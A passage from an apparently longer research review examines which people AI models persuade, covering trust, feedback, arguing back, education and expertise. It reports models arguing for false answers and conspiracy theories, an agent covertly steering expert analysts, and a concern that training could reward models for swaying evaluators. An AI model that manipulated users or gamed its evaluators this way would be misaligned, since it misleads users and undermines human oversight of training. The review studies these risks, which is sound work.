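Jones and colleagues also changed how much reason people had to trust the adviser. In some groups, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, so by the fifth they knew how often the adviser had been right. In others, they never saw it. The table gives the share of people who switched to an AI adviser's answer in the last conversation:

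| Experiment | Initial confidence | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people relied much less on the model with the bad record. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. But in the first experiment, even with feedback, the model that had never been right still persuaded 61% of people when they were unsure of their own answers.

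Trust in AI seems to start high and fall when people learn about errors. In the fourth experiment, before the adviser had any record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. The adviser's record also mattered more for the AI. Its success rate was 55% with a mixed record and 90% with a perfect one, while the rates for human advisers were 45% and 51%, which was not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to keep behaving as it has, or that the human advisers explained even correct answers too poorly to earn much credit.

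In the third experiment, the last argument was always for a wrong answer, even when the adviser had been right every time before. Among people who had seen from feedback that this adviser was reliable, 67% (the figure in the table) gave up a correct answer after its last argument, despite having had 95% confidence in that answer. Only 38% did so among people who had the same adviser but no feedback. Each group had between 39 and 61 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference that large. Feedback protected people from a model that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more likely to be misled by a model that was usually right.

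The no-feedback groups noticed some of the errors. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, false arguments succeeded 57% of the time and true ones 84%. Yet people who had heard four false arguments were just as willing to follow the model in the fifth conversation. The researchers' explanation is that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

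The feedback in these experiments was immediate and always correct, which ordinary users seldom get. They often ask a model about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear and have several possible causes, and users who give the advice a thumbs up usually do so before seeing any results.

The company could give annotators feedback on their judgment by mixing in answers whose quality it already knew and telling them how well they had judged those answers. Comparing annotators with their colleagues is a weaker check, because they may all have misjudged the same answer. Feedback could also backfire, as it seems to have done in the third experiment. If a model does well on the answers that the company can check, annotators may learn to rely on it and then approve bad answers that nobody checks.

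### Do trust questionnaires predict who moves?

If trust in AI determines how far people move, a simple questionnaire might identify susceptible people in advance. The main evidence that it can comes from Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. Their data come from the Talk2AI project, in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each person discussed the same subject every week: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation.

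Before each conversation, participants completed questionnaires about their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how strongly they still held their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the model seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change. More agreeable and more extraverted people also reported more change, as did people who enjoy effortful thinking. The measured traits and conversation features together explained about 17% of the variation in reported change. When the statistical model also allowed each person to have their own typical level of change, the figure rose to 55%. So some people reported more change than others week after week, for reasons the questionnaires mostly didn't capture.

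The claim in the title is much stronger than this evidence. The main outcome is self-reported opinion change, which Carrillo and colleagues advise reading as a sense of having been influenced. Some people may choose higher numbers on every slider, which would produce stable differences between people and a link between trust and reported change even if nobody's opinion changed. Agreeable people may also find it rude to say that a ten-turn conversation had no effect on them.

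The ratings of conviction don't establish whether people resisted persuasion, because participants first gave a rating after the first conversation. People who held their initial arguments strongly after one conversation usually still did after the next, which the researchers interpret as resistance. But if the first conversation had weakened everyone's conviction, the later ratings could still look stable.

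The design, which *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail, has further problems. Every participant had conversations, so there is no control group to show what people would have said without them. The researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject, but did not instruct them to persuade. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. If people who found the model annoying or unconvincing were more likely to drop out, the remaining group would not show how everyone responds.

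Participants answered the trust questionnaire every week, so from the second week onwards their answers might reflect how earlier conversations had gone. Someone impressed by the model in week one could report both more trust and more opinion change in week two. Also, 69 of the 770 participants had never heard of language models like ChatGPT, so they had no existing attitude to report at the start.

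Even a real link between trust and persuasion would not show that *only* susceptible people change their minds. If distrustful people moved by 5 points and trusting people by 15, trust would be a strong moderator, but the model would have persuaded both groups. To support the stronger claim, a study would need a control group and evidence that the effect among distrustful people was close to zero.

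An American experiment found no clear link between trust and persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a short tutorial in which people play the part of a language model going through training. They randomly assigned 274 adults to the tutorial or a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a good cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones.

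The tutorial cut the odds that people would pay or choose the promoted hotel by 42%. It didn't change their trust in AI any more than the video did, so it must have worked in some other way. People with more trust in AI were barely more likely to go along with the agent, and the difference could easily be due to chance (β = .04, p = .62).

In Fan and colleagues' study, each additional point of initial trust on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of going along with the agent by 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.39. For a three-point difference in trust, that interval runs from odds about a quarter lower to odds 2.7 times as high. The estimate is too imprecise to show that trust is irrelevant, because it is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

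Like Talk2AI, their experiment also had no comparison group without a persuasive agent. Some people would have given to the charity or picked the promoted hotel anyway, so the analysis shows whether trusting people said yes more often, not whether the agent changed their decisions more. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to, since Talk2AI found that trusting people feel more influenced, and this experiment couldn't show whether the agent changed their behavior more.

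### Saying and doing

Researchers who study automation distinguish between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour. The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had always been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it in the last conversation. Chance switching explains some of that, but the rate was still clearly above the 40% estimated for chance alone.

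In the second experiment, without feedback, people correctly reported that the adviser with a perfect record had made fewer errors than the others. But they were about as likely to follow an adviser that had never been right as the one with the perfect record. In both cases, people's ratings reflected the adviser's quality better than their decisions did.

People's stated trust in AI might not match how far it moves them. Questionnaires usually ask about AI in general, while the s in the updating model is the weight that someone gives to a particular source on a particular question. A person might distrust chatbots and still accept one's explanation of why two balls hit the ground together, because the explanation itself seems to make sense. Someone else might say they trust AI because it writes good emails, but ignore everything it says about immigration.

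A general questionnaire about susceptibility predicted persuasion only slightly better. In the first three experiments combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to be persuaded, mainly because people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so giving in to the adviser may have affected how they described themselves.

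A better test would measure people's reliance on advice through their behaviour before the persuasion trial begins. Researchers could give people advice on a few unrelated questions and record how far they shift towards it. They could then check whether the size of that shift predicts the difference between the treated and control groups in a separate trial. This would measure something much closer to s than asking people whether they trust AI, but it wouldn't explain why some people rely on advice more than others.

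### Arguing back

People may also be easier to persuade because they don't bother to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others believed they were talking with a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, which always opposed the participant's initial view.

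People argued less and were more persuaded when they believed they were talking with an AI. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people therefore saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind.

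In the updating model, arguing with the AI affects p, a person's certainty, more than s, their trust in the AI. Each time people defend a view, they produce another reason to hold it, so they become more certain. Someone who stays quiet doesn't get this protection against persuasion, even if they don't particularly trust the AI.

Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message to which they couldn't reply. An annotator who compares two finished answers also can't reply to either, so the effect should mainly affect users, who rate a model during a conversation.

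Other evidence is mixed on whether it matters that people think they are talking with an AI. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a debate experiment with GPT-4 in which people who believed their opponent was an AI shifted more. But the participants formed that belief themselves, and the arguments that convinced them may also have sounded like a machine's. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as one.

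In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people with a human adviser did no better than chance at guessing whether the adviser was an AI. Those who thought it was an AI were about as likely to switch answers as those who didn't. But these questions had right answers, and people may feel less need to defend an answer about physics than a preference for morning exercise.

It is also unclear whether encouraging evaluators to argue back would protect them. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case by challenging the model. It defended its original answer more strongly as they pushed harder. Arguing may strengthen people's own views, as Tomaino suggests, but it also gives the model another chance to produce an argument that persuades them.

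Pushing back sometimes exposes a false argument. When the models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues argued for a wrong answer, they conceded in 11% of conversations with people who initially disagreed and 3% of conversations with people who initially agreed. All the concessions came from GPT-4.5, and almost half were on the sourdough question, where the false answer is hard to defend. The fourth experiment left that question out, and GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations.

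## Do education, reflective thinking and expertise protect people?

Education and expertise help people recognise wrong answers in subjects they know. They don't seem to help much when AI-written arguments favour one of several reasonable options, because then there is no mistake to find. The evidence is contradictory on whether people who enjoy thinking are harder to persuade.

### Two predictions about careful thinkers

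Careful thinkers might resist persuasion because they notice when an argument is weak. But because they pay more attention to arguments, a message full of good evidence might move them further than it moves someone who is barely reading. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo combined these ideas in the 1980s in the elaboration likelihood model. According to this theory, people respond mainly to the quality of a message's arguments when they think hard about it, and more to things like the speaker's confidence or apparent expertise when they don't.

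Suppose careless readers move by 8 points whatever they read, while careful readers move by 15 points after a strong argument and 1 point after a weak one. If a study used equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, both groups would move by 8 points on average, and the researchers might conclude that careful thinking doesn't matter. They would find careful readers easier to persuade if they used only strong arguments, and harder if they used only weak ones.

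A strong argument here means one that seems strong to the reader. Language models can produce detailed, relevant claims that are false, and a careful reader who can't check an invented statistic may give it more weight than a careless reader who skips it.

Researchers measure careful thinking in two main ways. The cognitive reflection test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. The best known goes like this: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and anyone who checks their first answer can find the mistake with simple arithmetic. (The test therefore partly measures arithmetic too, and people who take a lot of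 surveys may already know the answers.)

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and researchers measure it by self-report. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of whether people notice a chatbot's errors, participants rated how well six statements described them, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Someone who enjoys complicated arguments can still give the intuitive wrong answer on a cognitive reflection test, so a result for need for cognition may not hold for cognitive reflection.

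### Conflicting results on need for cognition

People with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but those in the Talk2AI project of Carrillo and colleagues reported more opinion change.

The tasks were quite different. Many of the questions in the first study resemble the cognitive reflection test, and the sourdough question is a version of one of Frederick's problems. Jones and colleagues tried out their questions on 90 students, who averaged 47% accuracy, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Working through questions like these can show that the adviser is wrong. Thinking through an opinion about climate change, one of the Talk2AI topics, may instead turn up considerations that the person hadn't thought of.

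If that explains the conflict, people who enjoy thinking should have resisted the adviser's false arguments more than the true ones. If they resisted both equally, they were more stubborn rather than more discerning. The overall rate of persuasion doesn't show which of these happened.

The first study recorded whether people changed their answers, while Talk2AI asked how much they felt the conversation had changed their views. People who enjoy thinking may enjoy such conversations more, or be readier to say that one gave them something to think about. Neither result comes from a comparison with people who had no conversation. In the first study, participants who like thinking may have changed fewer answers because they guessed less the first time.

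Chance is another possible explanation, because the effects are small. In the first study, need for cognition was only one part of the susceptibility questionnaire. Even on the whole questionnaire, a person scoring one standard deviation above the average and a person scoring one standard deviation below it would differ by only about 8 percentage points in their likelihood of being persuaded. An effect that small can easily disappear or reverse from one study to the next.

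The most important difference between the studies is probably how they measured persuasion. People saying they changed their minds is weaker evidence than people changing their answers, so the first study deserves more weight, at least for questions with right answers, where we can tell whether a change was an improvement or a mistake.

Opinions can't be checked in this way. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people of different ages watched a video of ChatGPT producing arguments against their judgments on moral dilemmas. The paper calls those who revised their judgments susceptible, but notes that they may have updated sensibly, left the thinking to ChatGPT, conformed, or given in to undue persuasion. A careful thinker who changes their mind after hearing a good argument about ethics hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

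### Education and misleading explanations

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether a convincing explanation can keep people trusting an AI's answer when the answer is wrong. The 205 participants came from an American university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw 40 questions on subjects ranging from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong, but a language model wrote persuasive explanations for all of them. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

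| Education | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 4.63 | 4.37 | 0.26 |
| Some college or associate degree | 4.73 | 4.54 | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.94 | 4.38 | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 4.97 | 4.38 | 0.59 |
| Doctorate or professional degree | 4.85 | 4.34 | 0.51 |

The difference between right and wrong answers was largest among people with a master's degree and smallest among people with some college. The last row is based on only seven people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan conclude that less educated people are more vulnerable to misleading explanations.

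The table supports a narrower conclusion, that more education went with being better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but hardly at all with less trust in wrong answers. People who had only finished high school trusted wrong answers no more than people with a master's degree did. The master's group was better at telling the two apart because they trusted right answers more. They also trusted wrong answers a little less than the some-college group did, but more than half of their advantage over that group still came from trusting right answers more.

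How much education helps an evaluator depends on the task. Graduates should do better at picking the better of two answers, because that requires trusting the right one more. But when evaluators see a single answer and press thumbs up if it seems trustworthy, those with a master's degree may approve about as many wrong answers as those without one.

Even the master's group wasn't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If ratings followed bell curves with the averages and spreads the study reports, a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time in the master's group. This would happen 53% of the time in the some-college group, compared with 50% for guessing.

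Age may also explain part of the difference between the education groups. The some-college group probably included many current students, and participants aged 18 to 24 also trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. That age group gave about 42% of all the ratings. The statistical tests treated each person's ratings as if they came from separate people, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. And since every answer came with an explanation, the study can't show how much the explanations themselves raised trust.

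Knowledge of the subject seems more likely to protect people than a degree itself. After each trust rating, participants chose a reason for it. When they said they were relying on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones, compared with 4.59 and 4.53 when they said they were relying on the explanation. People with bachelor's and master's degrees relied on their own knowledge more often, but participants as a whole did so for only a fifth of the wrong answers.

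This protection disappeared as the questions got harder. Participants trusted right answers about 1.3 points more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on the hardest questions.

Being well informed may help even less with political opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models that lean towards one side of an issue move people in that direction. Its preregistered moderators included how widely people follow the news, how familiar they are with language models and how much they trust them. None of these made a detectable difference, so the effect wasn't limited to people who pay little attention to politics.

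The main analysis had 1,523 participants, which is a small sample for comparing subgroups. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences in effect of about 7 points or more between two equal-sized subgroups. The null result therefore makes it unlikely that being well informed gives strong protection, but it does not rule out moderate protection.

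### Anthropic's trial of professional analysts

Expertise in the task itself ought to be a better defence than general education. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with such experts by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

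The data described a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advice service. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or close it, and would extend it only if it raised productivity by about 3% or 4%. The board hadn't said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to make several decisions themselves. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

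| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the farms' productivity levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
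| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

For each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. None of the participants knew or guessed this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch sides if the data clearly favoured the other option.

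On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so participants would have agreed with it about half the time if they had ignored it. Switching the agent's support from the alternative to a given option raised the share of participants choosing that option from about 14% to about 86%, a shift of 72 percentage points.

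The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.069) because each person made only one recommendation. It is compatible with anything from no effect to a shift of about 35 points.

The agent may also have affected the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, explains that each analytical choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted from the four coin flips alone whether a participant would recommend extending or closing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore weigh the final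 question independently and still reach the answer the coin flips had made likely.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

People usually justify a choice by giving their reasons, not where they first heard them, so evaluators who leave the agent out of their explanations aren't necessarily denying its influence. But this means a company can't tell from the explanations whether evaluators judged independently. Turner similarly argues that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

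Older research on experts, which didn't involve language models, found something similar. An essay in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

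### How far the analysts' result reaches

Both options were defensible in every decision, so following the agent was not a mistake. Many participants probably had no opinion beforehand. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the updating model from the previous section, someone with no prior view has a certainty, p, close to zero and moves almost all the way to the agent's view, even if they have little trust in the agent. An agreement rate of 86% on such questions doesn't mean the agent could have talked the same people into an obvious error.

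Relying on the agent may even have been sensible. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But these percentages represent about six flawed analyses without AI and three with the agent, and people who choose to work without AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

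Participants who had already taken a side provide better evidence of persuasion. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Participants rarely took a position first, so this result probably rests on a few dozen decisions, but it still shows that having an opinion did not protect most of them.

The participants were experts in the method but not in farming. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on whether to measure yield by area or by cost, and the trial can't show how one would have responded. Just under a third of the participants were also fairly new to analysis, with two years' experience or less.

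The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could in principle have influenced it. This matters more for the borderline result on the final recommendation than for the 72-point shift, which is too large to depend on small analysis choices.

Instructing the agent to take a side was artificial, but agents favor some options even without such instructions. With no assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, it would therefore tend to push the people who rely on it in the same direction.

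Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家. But with only 50 people, the trial could have missed even large differences. If half of them were highly experienced, and each person's four decisions were independent of each other, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more in how often the two halves agreed with the agent, such as 79% in one and 93% in the other. The difference would have to be larger if some people tended to follow the agent every time.

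The overall agreement rate limits how much qualifications can have protected people. According to 新智元, about 65% of the participants had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. If all of them had ignored the agent and everyone else had followed it every time, the overall rate would have been about 68%. The actual rate was 86%, so the agent must have influenced many of the better-qualified analysts too.

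### What expert evaluators can and can't catch

Experts have a clearer advantage when a model's work contains errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Participants who handed more of the work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the test. With 20 participants, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the finding that people who used their own knowledge were better at spotting wrong answers.

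Anthropic's analysts may have had the same skills but no errors to catch with them. KIberblick points out that checking a decision only for mistakes won't reveal this kind of influence, because nothing about the decision is wrong.

Skill doesn't guarantee that people use a machine's advice well, either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they had the computer's help. Six is a very small sample, and if the researchers chose these readers for their results without the computer, part of the decline could be regression to the mean.

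Choosing educated or expert evaluators therefore mostly changes which questions a model can sway them on. A company that hires programmers to rate code will probably approve less broken code, but the programmers may still defer to the model about which of two working designs is better, or how much risk is acceptable in a release. If training rewards the model for persuading them on these questions, the company will find it hard to notice, because it has no right answers to check their ratings against and other experts who read the same argument may agree with them.

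One precaution is to ask for the evaluator's judgment before the model gives its own. KIberblick reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest this for agents, and also suggest having the agent make the best case for every option. A company could have its experts rate two designs, show them the model's argument, and then have them rate the designs again. Showing the argument to only a random half of the experts would also let the company measure how much the argument changed their ratings.

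## Does everyone move a little, or do a few move a lot?

People of different parties, ages and education levels usually move in the same direction after hearing the same argument. Where researchers have found differences between groups, the most affected group typically moves about twice as far as the least affected. Limited evidence suggests that individuals within those groups differ much more than the groups do.

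### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has argued that persuasion works in much the same way on different kinds of people. Coppock's doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), reports 20 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty. Some participants read or watched something persuasive, such as a newspaper opinion piece, a video or a summary of research, and others didn't. Coppock compared the effects between Republicans and Democrats, between men and women, and between people with and without a college degree.

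At the start, when Republicans supported something more than average, Democrats tended to support it less, and vice versa (r = −0.72). But the effects of the messages on the two parties were strongly correlated (r = 0.86), as were the effects on men and women (r = 0.90) and on the two education groups (r = 0.95). Coppock also compared groups by prior opinion and by combinations of traits, and found no group that moved away from the message.

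The correlations between the parties are weaker evidence of equal effects than they seem. If Democrats always moved exactly twice as far as Republicans, the correlation would be perfect. It would also be high if both groups just tended to move in the direction each message argued, because some messages argued for a policy and others against it.

Coppock developed the argument in the book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). The 2021 draft distinguishes two forms of the claim. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, and the weak form is that it never moves groups in opposite directions. Coppock accepts that the strong form is false, because large experiments sometimes find a difference, such as an effect of 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. But Coppock thinks such differences rarely matter politically. The typical effect of an opinion piece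 or video advertisement is about 5 points.

The claim covers only facts and arguments. Learning which party supports a policy can push Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion during the COVID-19 pandemic.

One of the book's experiments shows how widely effects can differ and still be called "similar". Some participants read an article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and then everyone rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 online workers, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it moved them by 0.52 and 0.29 points respectively. Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel. Both parties moved in the same direction, but Republicans moved about twice as far. Among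 the online workers, the published standard errors imply that chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (2023). John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Jamie Druckman pointed out that Coppock doesn't explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message, which are important in the elaboration likelihood model.

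Which group moved more can even depend on the scale used to measure the change. Coppock gives the example of support for same-sex marriage, which rose between 2001 and 2019 by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. But Republican support started much lower, so relative to its starting level it grew by 76%, compared with 65% for Democrats.

### Similar groups can contain very different people

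Suppose that 10% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats move by 50 points, and nobody else moves. Both parties then move by 5 points on average, the typical effect Coppock describes. If susceptible people are equally common among men and women, and among graduates and non-graduates, those groups also move by 5 points on average, so the effects are parallel across groups even though 90% of people haven't changed their minds.

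Coppock acknowledges in his dissertation that experiments can estimate average effects for groups but not effects on individuals. He made his book's main claim more careful on this point as he revised it. In the 2019 draft, he wrote that "everyone" responds in the same direction and by about the same amount, but in the 2021 draft he wrote that people from different groups do. The publisher's summary still says that "most everyone" moves at least a little, which group averages can't establish.

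In the flat-tax experiment, the recorded effects can't have been uniform, because people could answer only in whole numbers. For the online Democrats to move up by 0.54 points on average, about half of them could have moved up one step, or 9% could have gone all the way from 1 to 7. (Their underlying opinions might still have shifted evenly, with only the people near a boundary changing their answer.)

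Coppock's participants also received the same text or video as others in their condition, whereas a chatbot replies to each person differently. That could make effects more equal if the model finds an argument that suits each person, or less equal if some people give it much more information to use.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. Hearing the case for one candidate instead of the other made a difference of 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures compare two persuasive conversations, so if both worked equally well, each moved people by about half as much.

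In the supplement, the researchers used causal forests, which search for traits that go with larger effects, to see which Canadian and Polish voters moved furthest. The most important trait in Canada was trust in AI, with more trusting people moving further. In Poland it was age, with older people moving less. The analysis also included education, income, religion, political interest, everyday use of AI and several other traits.

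A trait is "important" here if the forest often divided people by it, especially in its early divisions. The effect may not have differed greatly between people with different values of that trait. Traits with many possible values, such as age, also tend to score higher on this measure because they offer more places to divide.

Lin and colleagues graph the predicted effects but don't state how large the gap was between the most and least movable voters. Each graph changes one trait while holding the others at their median, so it can't show how far someone with several risk factors would move. The results are also uncertain, and a different sample could easily have put another trait first. The researchers ran both forests as exploratory analyses after the experiments. The Canadian forest used only the 766 participants who had the standard version of the conversation, and the researchers set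 some of them aside to test its predictions.

In the supplement's simpler comparisons for the US presidential election, the effect of hearing the case for Donald Trump instead of Kamala Harris was slightly larger for people who had leaned further towards Trump, by 0.8 points per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.5). Among Harris's supporters who weren't already certain to vote, hearing the case for Harris instead of Trump raised how likely they said they were to vote by 5.2 points, compared with a difference of 0.5 points among those already at 100%. This is little evidence of a difference in susceptibility, because people at 100% have no room to rise.

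A smaller US experiment, about a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, did have a control group. The AI raised support by 14.8 points among 99 strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 points among 209 strong supporters. Opponents may have been easier to move, but the two groups heard different arguments. The estimate for opponents is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 24 points.

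### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed evidence from the four conspiracy-theory experiments mentioned earlier. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A random half then talked with a model instructed to argue for the theory, and the other half with a model instructed to argue against it. Afterwards, all participants rated their belief again.

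| Model | Average rise after arguing for (points) | Average fall after arguing against (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |

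The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points among people who talked with it, even when it was told to raise belief.

In the first experiment, people moved about as far on average when the model argued for the theory as when it argued against it, but large changes were more common when it argued against. In that condition, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

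These are before-and-after changes, so they include ordinary fluctuation in people's answers. The researchers left out a control group because earlier studies had found almost no average change among people who talked with an AI about something else. But large rises and falls can cancel out to an average near zero.

Fluctuation probably doesn't explain everything, though. If everyone had moved by the average amount, plus random fluctuation with a standard deviation of 14 points, only 2% or 3% of people in each condition would have moved by 40 points. Random fluctuation should also be about equally common in the two conditions, so it can't easily explain why one had more than twice as many large changes as the other. The scale may explain part of that difference. Participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by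 40. Even so, these results suggest that a minority moved much further than the rest.

The researchers also ran a causal forest on all four experiments. There was no control group, so the forest estimated a swing for each person, which is how much belief in a theory rises among similar people who hear the case for it plus how much it falls among those who hear the case against it. The estimated swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

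Among people's traits, attitudes to AI best predicted the swing. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with a swing 5.4 points larger, while frequent users of AI had swings about 4 points smaller. If people who use AI often also tend to trust it more, a study that measured only one of these traits could underestimate its importance. More educated people were slightly harder to move, and women were easier to move than men, mainly when the model argued against the theory. Political views, religiosity, race and age had no reliable link with the swing, so the age difference found in Poland didn't reappear.

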